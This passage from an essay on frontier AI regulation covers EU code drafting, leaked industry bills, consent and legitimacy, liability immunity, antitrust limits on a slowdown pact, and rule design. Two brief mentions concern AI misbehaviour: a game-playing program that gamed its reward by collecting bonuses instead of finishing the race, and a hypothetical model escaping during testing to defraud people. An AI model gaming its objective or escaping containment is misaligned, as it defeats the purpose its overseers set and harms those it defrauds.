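The evidence of unequal access is fairly strong. The Act invites model providers to take part in drawing up codes and gives everyone else a supporting role, so some inequality was by design. It is harder to show that access changed the text. The chairs could have had their own reasons for demoting discrimination, which other European laws already cover and which is difficult to test for in a general-purpose model. The partial reversal in the final version also suggests that public criticism influenced them. Critics could respond in time only because the chairs published their drafts.

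Some disputes continued after the drafting ended. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the campaigners had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that consultancies hired to support the work had conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into a possible discrepancy between the Act and the Code. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a model, but the Code allegedly allows exceptions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). If the allegation is right, the voluntary Code has relaxed a duty that only the legislature should be able to relax.

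European standards bodies are also preparing technical standards for the Act, with less publicity. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the bodies working on AI were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Small organisations can rarely spare an expert for years of committee meetings, which is an example of the collective action problem Olson described.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

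In the United States, a developer drafted proposed legislation. In June 2026, Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, fighting the Pentagon in court and watching Congress negotiate over state AI laws. Anthropic's staff later turned the framework into legislative language and gave it to what Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called "a small number of congressional offices". Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October.

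Much of the criticism concerned preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but left child-safety laws in place. In exchange, independent evaluators would have assessed the developers. But the evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or decided what counted as a safe model. Only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, added that a developer could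 have paid its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Critics also attacked the risk thresholds. The government could have petitioned a court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Cimino replied, correctly, that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law, but the draft used them for a different purpose. California law uses them to help define the dangers a company must plan for, so higher figures mean fewer dangers to plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they limited when the government could act, and the added word "imminent" tightened that limit.

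Cimino defended the principle of a national standard, noting that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in return for a "very strong federal standard", and that Anthropic would revise its language to preserve more of the states' role. He also welcomed further discussion of the thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement and answered it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He argued that the draft failed Cimino's own test, and that a company offering such a text as a template showed what compromise it could accept. He seems right that the draft failed the test, since a federal standard that no agency can update is not very strong in a field that changes every few months.

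According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the language, that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the preemption wording was too broad. He had not read the text. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the lobbying personally.

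Amodei's admission makes a deliberate plot less likely, but it doesn't make the process look better. His company gave congressional offices a nearly complete statute that he had not read, and the public saw it only because someone leaked it. If the offices had introduced it with few changes, voters would not have known whose wording it was. Within days, publication led the company to promise revisions.

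### OpenAI's blueprint and the demand for government standards

In a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress build on the three state frontier laws and then override them. It also proposed that Congress strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. The company wrote that democratic governments must "ultimately determine the rules".

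In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examined the blueprint clause by clause. The blueprint's central requirement was a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The blueprint left "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depended on it. No accepted methods existed for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI proposed that CAISI work with developers to create these methods.

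Khan accepted that a government evaluator would need access to models, up-to-date methods and talent that the developers now hold. But the government could acquire all of these, so joint development is a choice made for speed. With only about five frontier labs to cover, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Khan also warned that if Congress overrode the state laws on the day the statute passed, and the tests took years to develop, neither set of rules would work in the meantime.

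OpenAI promised in its blueprint not to burden startups, but Khan compared the proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth on the road into the frontier tier. The burden depends on who pays for them and where the threshold for that tier lies, and OpenAI specified neither.

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, rejected this division of labour in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for any federal law to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, and several AI researchers signed as individuals. Anthropic's draft, which became public a month later, did not meet the demands for government-set standards or for a federal minimum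 that states could exceed.

The letter addresses who should have authority over the standards, but not how officials would know what to write. An agency with legal power and few specialists might copy a developer's framework and publish it as a government standard. OpenAI's plan could have a similar result under the name of cooperation. In either case, the government needs people who can say when a company's proposed test is inadequate and write a better one.

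### When a company asks for rules

Critics on both the left and the right have raised the charge of regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejected President Trump's view that no regulation was needed but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser who had attacked the draft bill's compute threshold, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). When Amodei published a further plan for federal law on 30 November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside his company.

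A company can have a legitimate reason to ask for regulation. Suppose a developer wants to spend three months testing a model, and a rival will release a similar one tomorrow. If the developer tests alone, it loses customers and the public still gets an untested model. A rule that binds both companies lets it test without losing customers to the rival. The developer's staff may also have seen models fail in ways that outsiders have not. Hashim, a severe critic of Anthropic's draft, thought its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill in Congress. A developer should know more about these subjects than a congressional office does.

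Self-protection can be legitimate too. Hashim described the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. A developer given an order under unpublished criteria has good reason to want a judge involved, and someone with no stake in the company could want the same. But Hashim also quoted Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about enforcement against everyone.

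Motives are hard to establish, and a sincere company can still write a bad clause, so it is more useful to look at what each clause does, especially who pays for it and who can change it later. A duty to protect models from theft costs its sponsor money and has an obvious public purpose. A ban on government standards for evaluators protects the sponsor from future costs, and the company's knowledge of AI does not justify it. The accusations from Sacks and Hashim can both be right about the same bill, since it could be expensive for a small developer and still too weak to stop a large one.

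### What would reduce the dependence

The most important remedy is expertise inside government, which is affordable because there are so few firms. An agency that hired 200 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each would spend $100 million a year, about 0.25% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its latest quarterly rate. Ordinary civil service pay would not attract them, so Congress would have to allow higher salaries, as it has for several financial regulators. The agency would also need a legal right to see models and logs. Casar could ask for the logs but, acting alone, could not compel the company to produce them.

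Once the experts are in place, an open docket would show who influenced them. A docket is the public file of a rulemaking, in which an agency publishes its proposal, collects comments and explains its decision. Khan pointed out that a body able to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, and that public consultation helps limit this. For many of its rules, the Federal Communications Commission goes further and requires anyone who lobbies its staff in a private meeting to file a summary in the docket, usually within two business days. An AI regulator could copy that requirement almost word for word, with a confidential annex for details that would help an attacker. Such a requirement would have resolved much of the complaint about the European workshops, because participants who were not in the room could have replied to what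 the companies said there.

Legislatures need a similar disclosure rule for drafts that companies supply. American lobbyists already report their spending and the bills they discuss, but they need not publish text they supply or name each office that receives it. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, so Congress cannot forbid companies to draft bills, but the Supreme Court upheld mandatory disclosure by lobbyists in 1954. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill in July. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption. Anthropic's text received similar scrutiny only by accident. A disclosure rule might push companies to give advice by telephone instead, so it should cover calls and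 meetings as well as documents.

Openness helps only people who have time to read what officials publish. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations. These groups need funding as much as they need a seat. Since the 1980s, California has required utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision on rates or service. A levy on frontier developers could similarly fund technical staff for public-interest groups. The regulator should not choose the recipients alone, because it would be tempted to favor groups friendly to it, and the companies should have no say in the choice.

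Limits on moving between regulator and firm are the hardest remedy to get right. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported that Anthropic had hired several former Biden administration officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI safety institute, and also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. In Europe, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as an AI envoy. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner's claim that he owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. Neither case proves that anyone broke a rule, but an official who hopes for a job at a developer, or owns its shares, has a reason to treat it leniently.

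American law bars senior bank examiners from taking paid work from a bank they examined for one year after they leave the regulator. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) describes similar guidance for the EU's decentralised agencies on cooling-off periods and declarations of interest. In AI, nearly every employer of such specialists might be a regulated firm, so a cooling-off period could mean a year without work, which is a heavy penalty. The government could pay salaries during that period and require new recruits to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. An agency with 200 specialists could assign someone else to those decisions, but one with a dozen might have nobody left who understood the model.

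## What the consent of firms and the public adds

Even a regulator with many experts of its own would have an easier job if the companies had agreed to its rules. Agreement might also answer the complaint that a legislature has singled them out, since a company that signed a rule can hardly call it an imposition. Officials could realistically ask every frontier developer to agree, because there are so few. But a company may agree only because refusing would ruin it, and its agreement does not show that the people its models could harm also consent.

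### Consent as a source of authority

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic argument that authority depends on consent. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it. Few people have ever expressly agreed, so Locke also counted tacit consent. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, consents to obey its laws while there. On that reasoning, a developer consents to SB 53 by doing business in California. David Hume objected in 1748 that, by the same logic, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

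In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. People must know that their consent is at issue, have a definite period in which to object, and know when it ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences for them. Simmons concluded that very few citizens have consented to their governments in this sense.

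Frontier developers meet the early conditions for consent better than most citizens do, because their lawyers track bills and hearing dates. But a developer that objects must still obey the law unless it gives up a market as large as California or the EU. Staying in the market is therefore poor evidence of consent, and a signature is better evidence if the company could have refused to sign without serious loss.

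A company's refusal also matters less morally than a person's. Locke's argument starts from the natural freedom of human beings, whereas a corporation exists only because a legal system created it. A rule can harm a company's staff and shareholders, but executives sign on their behalf, often without asking them.

Suppose that each company independently has an 80% chance of accepting a proposed rule. Five companies would all accept it about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), whereas 50 would almost never all agree. So unanimity is feasible for frontier AI, but it gives each company a veto. If the rule is worth $50 million to each of the other four, the last company to sign can hold out for concessions that cost the others up to $200 million in total. A sixth developer that arrives next year will not have agreed to the rule. Unanimity among the firms also leaves out the public, which bears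 most of the risk. The firms' agreement doesn't justify that risk, just as two drivers' agreement to race through a town doesn't justify the danger to pedestrians.

### Authority without agreement

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed a test of legitimate authority that does not require consent. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate for someone who would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. A developer already has a strong reason not to expose the public to a catastrophe. If following a regulator's rules helps the developer act better on that reason, the regulator has authority over it, whether or not it consents.

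A developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. But if it is losing customers to a rival, it may misjudge when to release the model, and a less expert official without that pressure may judge better. The official would probably be worse than the company's engineers, however, at choosing a training method. Raz accepted that authority can vary by subject in this way, so his test supports rules about testing and release more strongly than rules about how to build a model.

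In "Political Legitimacy and Democracy" (2002), the philosopher Allen Buchanan asked instead how some people can be justified in wielding power over their equals. He answered that a government must protect the basic rights of the people it governs, by means that respect those rights. Where democratic institutions are possible, people must also have an equal say in who makes the laws. He rejected consent as a requirement because no actual state could meet it.

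On this account, an elected legislature can bind five developers that all object. The argument is weaker for a technical standard that an agency writes years after the vote. It also does not cover the billions of people who could be harmed by an American model but cannot vote in American elections. Even so, Raz and Buchanan explain better than Locke why a rule that protects outsiders can bind a company that rejects it. The companies' consent is still useful evidence. If rivals with opposed interests all accept a rule, it is probably workable, though they may have accepted it because its burdens fall on someone else.

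### Signing the European Code

The EU has tried to get companies' agreement without depending on it. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the Commission then invited developers to sign it. Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI.

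The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance with the AI Act another way. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

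xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, and Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that decline to sign forgo the legal certainty signatories get. So xAI has an easier way to show that it meets its safety duties, but must prove by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Meta remains free to argue for a narrower reading of the Act, but must persuade the Commission case by case. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

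The AI Act binds all these companies whether or not they signed the Code, so Meta could not veto the law by refusing to sign. This arrangement is sensible because the Commission gained the cooperation of most leading developers while the duties still came from an elected legislature.

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Whether the Commission did so depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that a threat makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, while an offer makes them better off. But a company's expectations can be unfair, so Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), compared the proposal with what the person has a right to. Meta has no right to the lighter paperwork that signatories get, so withholding it is not coercion. It would be coercion if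 the Commission inspected Meta more harshly than the law warranted because it had refused to sign.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell these apart when nearly every comparable company has signed, because nobody can see what normal scrutiny looks like. The Commission could help by publishing the kinds of evidence it will accept from a company that has not signed. The voluntary US framework for testing models raises the same doubt if a developer joins mainly because it fears an order.

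### Certification in exchange for legal protection

A legislature could also leave developers free to stay out of a scheme and pay them to join, by protecting them from lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the fullest version of this idea while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes such schemes. It would work as follows:

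1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses several private bodies to write safety standards.
2. A developer that wants to join chooses one of these bodies, which certifies it and audits it every year.
3. While certified, the developer is immune from tort claims (private suits for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. It loses the immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.

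The developer would remain liable for harm it itself caused, for example if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people. Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI with other general-purpose technologies. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster, for instance, cannot sue the telephone company. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a weapon, and a telephone company has no equivalent test for its callers. Ball also argues that almost any harm involving human-level intelligence might be foreseeable to the company that sells it, and he worries that juries with no knowledge of AI would end up writing the first standards.

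The firms would join freely, but future victims would give up a right to sue without anyone having asked them. Whether they would lose by it depends on how much safer certification makes the models. Ball says that victims receive roughly half of what courts award in tort cases, and most of the rest goes on lawyers and administration. Suppose that misuse causes a loss H with probability p, that victims win full damages from the developer with probability w, and that they keep half. Their expected uncovered loss is then

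pH(1 − w/2).

With the immunity they recover nothing from the developer, so their expected loss is p′H, where p′ is the probability of harm under certification. They are better off only if p′ is less than p(1 − w/2). If victims always won their cases, certification would have to cut the risk by more than half. If they won one case in five, a cut of more than 10% would be enough. The lower win rate seems more realistic for crimes that strangers commit with a chatbot, so the public could benefit from Ball's bargain. But the public would need some way to check that the risk had fallen.

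Ball expects that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. As a remedy, he would let the commission revoke that certifier's licence, which would remove the immunity from every developer it had certified. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it would be especially blunt in an industry of five companies, where revoking one licence might expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission would therefore be reluctant to revoke a licence, and certifiers would know that.

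A California bill, SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, proposed a similar exchange. The law firm Pillsbury described a version in which certification would give a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the developer had intentionally done wrong. According to a California Legislature analysis, both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom would bring the bill back with a different kind of legal protection.

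The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. It creates what the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to undergo an audit, and in a lawsuit an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The legislature kept the victims' right to sue but removed most of the developers' reason to join. Virginia has been even more cautious. Its legislature voted 84–14 and 40–0 to have a commission study the idea, as Fathom (2026) announced in April.

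### Access to chips

Control over advanced chips would give a government a far stronger inducement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run. These developers would at first notify the government of planned runs, and might eventually need its approval for each one. Belfield also proposed that a country be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulations.

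The plan depends on how few companies make the chips. Belfield says that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A developer that refused to join would have almost no other source of chips. Its consent would therefore fail Simmons's last condition, because refusing would end its business at the frontier.

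A company's consent does more to justify the rules when the government is offering its own chips. If the government gives participating companies time on a public supercomputer, a company that declines loses nothing it had a right to. If it forbids Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, to sell to companies that decline, it takes away their lawful access to chips and is in effect commanding them to join under threat of a penalty. That may still be good policy, since most laws also command people under threat of a penalty. But the government then has to justify the command by the danger and by its democratic authority, because the company's consent justifies very little.

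American property law offers a way to limit what officials may demand in such an exchange. In cases from 1987 and 1994, the Supreme Court held that officials who demand part of an owner's land in return for a building permit must show that the demand is connected to the harm the building would do and roughly proportional to it. On the same principle, a government could make access to chips depend on guarding the data centre against theft, but not on a chatbot giving favourable answers about the president.

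### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Developers could make a pact among themselves without the government. They seemed close to doing so in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly supported the call. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies need not wait for a waiver to begin.

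Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argued that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which gave customers less for their money. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs had no leaked emails. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explained that they treated Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and cited the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

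Sincere concern about safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason not to let agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, though many thought agency guidance would help. A joint test for biological risk would probably be easier to defend than a joint release date, because it restricts competition much less.

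The companies have found little support for an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to include a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could well preserve their lead.

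A statute removes the antitrust problem because each company then obeys a law instead of keeping a bargain with its rivals. Even the plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. A state, unlike Congress, can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy as its own and actively supervises what they do. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to a North Carolina dental board because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not supervise them. A state board on which AI developers set one another's limits would have the same weakness.

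A developer can also make commitments on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the legislation he was proposing. Such commitments carry much less antitrust risk, but a developer can drop them when a competitor pulls ahead.

### Whether agreement makes rules work better

Consent might still be worth having if companies obey rules they helped to shape and do not sue over them. American agencies have tested this through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency brings together representatives of the affected groups to agree on a draft rule. The agency then publishes the draft for comment as usual.

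Cary Coglianese's "Assessing Consensus" (1997) found that the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 completed negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its other rules. Opponents went to court over six of the 12 (50%), compared with 26% of the agency's significant rules in general. The sample is tiny, and agencies did not choose at random which rules to negotiate. Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, replied that Coglianese had measured the durations wrongly and that several of the suits did not attack what the negotiators had agreed. Still, there is little sign of the large savings that supporters had promised.

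One of the negotiations shows how a powerful participant can undo an agreement. In 1991 oil companies, ethanol producers, environmental groups and others agreed on rules for cleaner petrol. The ethanol industry then lobbied the White House for better terms, and the oil industry later went to court over a requirement that favoured ethanol. A frontier developer with access to the president could also lobby to change rules it had agreed to.

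Participants seem to like negotiation. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed 152 people who had taken part in making eight negotiated and six conventional rules at the same agency. Those who had negotiated rated both the process and the resulting rule more highly, and said they had learned more. Negotiated rules ended up in court about as often as conventional ones. The study covered only participants, so it cannot show what everyone else thought of the rules.

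A company may also comply more readily when officials treat it fairly, even if it never agreed to the rule. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite (1996) examined this idea in about 400 Australian nursing homes that government teams inspected against 31 standards. They found a weak overall link between how fairly managers thought the inspectors had treated them and the homes' later compliance. They also found that fairness had several parts, such as consistency and the chance to put one's case, which did not always go together.

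These findings carry over to frontier AI only in part. A nursing home manager deals with the inspector in person and can fix many problems the same week. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, lawyers handle the regulator, and the decision to delay a model may depend on a rival's release date or a coming share sale. Polite treatment by inspectors will not outweigh those commercial pressures. The environmental negotiations are a closer match because they involved large companies with their own lawyers and lobbyists. Those negotiations give little reason to expect that agreement would prevent lawsuits. Fair treatment may matter more to a developer's engineers and safety staff, who decide how candidly to answer an examiner's questions.

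### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that the public wants binding rules but doubts that anyone will enforce them well. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In Britain, a survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024 found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

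All three surveys predate the argument over a slowdown in September 2026, and opinions may have hardened since. Their questions were also about rules in general, so a respondent who wants safety to come before speed has not said whether a $500 million revenue threshold is fair, or how long a government should be able to hold back a model that might speed up medical research. The results are evidence of public support for having a regulator and against leaving the rules to the companies alone, but they cannot be taken as public consent to any particular rule.

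Citizens' assemblies can consider issues in more detail. Organisers choose members by lot and give them time to question experts before they make recommendations. In early 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss what the EU should do about AI. Their recommendations were not binding. Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants could propose principles and vote on them, but they had no authority over Anthropic, which decided what to do with the results.

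An assembly would be most useful on questions that expertise cannot settle, such as how much delay the public should accept to reduce a small chance of catastrophe. It could not make law, because nobody elected its members. Ireland dealt with that problem when it reconsidered its constitutional ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended a change in 2017, a parliamentary committee reviewed the proposal, and 66% of voters approved removing the ban in a referendum the next year.

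## Keeping rules prospective while the technology moves

Voters and companies who accept a rule accept it for the technology they know. Frontier AI changes within months, so a rule that nobody can revise will soon cover the wrong models or require the wrong tests. But if officials can revise it whenever they like, a developer planning a training run cannot know what the rule will require when the model is ready. Legislatures have tried to address both problems by writing rules that need less revision and by deciding in advance who may revise them and when.

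### Specific rules and general principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out the choice between specific rules and general principles for frontier AI before any American state had a frontier law. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For AI, a rule might prescribe a particular test for dangerous capabilities, while a principle might require systems to be "safe and secure". Officials settle the content of a rule when they draft it, but the content of a principle stays open until a company interprets it and acts, and the regulator then judges that interpretation.

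Most of the trade-off follows from that difference in timing. Companies can know what a rule requires before they act, and officials can easily check whether they complied. But the drafters have to know the right behaviour in advance, and companies may satisfy the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it built diesel cars to pass emissions tests. A principle lasts longer and lets companies use safety methods that no official has thought of, but it costs more to enforce and leaves more room for bias.

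Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as safety practices settle and regulators gain expertise. Some duties can be specific from the start, such as a duty for developers to report listed information. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles.

Having few regulated firms makes principles cheaper relative to detailed rules. The legal economist Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules cost more to write but less to apply. Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $5 million more to write than a principle but saves $100,000 each time officials apply it. The rule would recover its extra cost after 50 applications. With 5,000 regulated firms, officials would reach that number almost at once. With five developers that each release four models a year, it would take two and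 a half years, and the rule might be out of date by then.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can handle uncertainty because they are few and rich. These developers can afford more lawyers, but the lawyers still would not know whether "safe and secure" permits the next release. A regulator can give developers some advance notice of what the rule requires by publishing its interpretations, so that each decision makes the next one easier to predict.

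Later writers disagree about how much to leave to officials. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests combining broad statutory principles with guidelines that regulators can easily amend. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and less accountable. He would mostly leave new technology to the general law of injury, contract and fraud, which courts develop case by case.

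Dickinson's remedy, though, may be less prospective than guidance. A court that decides an injury case tells the company what reasonable care required only after someone has been hurt. That is acceptable for fraud, which everyone already knows not to commit, but much less so for questions with no settled answer, such as how long to test a model for biological risk. Guidance seems better for such questions, provided the regulator publishes a draft and a starting date, as it would for a rule.

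### How a stand-in measure drifts from its purpose

Specific rules often become outdated because legislators regulate something easier to measure than what they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, describes a rule as misspecified when such a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points rather than winning. The program drove in circles collecting the same bonuses, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

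A law that defines a technology badly can cover too little or too much. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. An appeals court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player because the player copied files from a hard drive. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when its law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to replace it.

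The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the American control on exports of supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. The limit doubled about once a year for nine years, but the control still failed. By the late 1990s buyers could link many unrestricted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so a single machine's MTOPS rating no longer measured what officials wanted to control. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006.

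*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026) makes a similar point about AI tests. It argues that replacing each failed test with a better one treats each failure as isolated, and that oversight bodies should be able to notice when their own measures are losing accuracy. An AI regulator could do this by testing a sample of models below its compute threshold every year. If several were as dangerous as those above it, the regulator would know that the threshold had failed.

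LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, although there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. A purpose clause gives developers some notice of later changes, because a developer that knows why the legislature chose 10^26 FLOP can better predict how the figure will change. The clause cannot replace revising the figure, because a court is unlikely to read 10^26 as 5 × 10^25.

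### Who may change a rule, and with what notice

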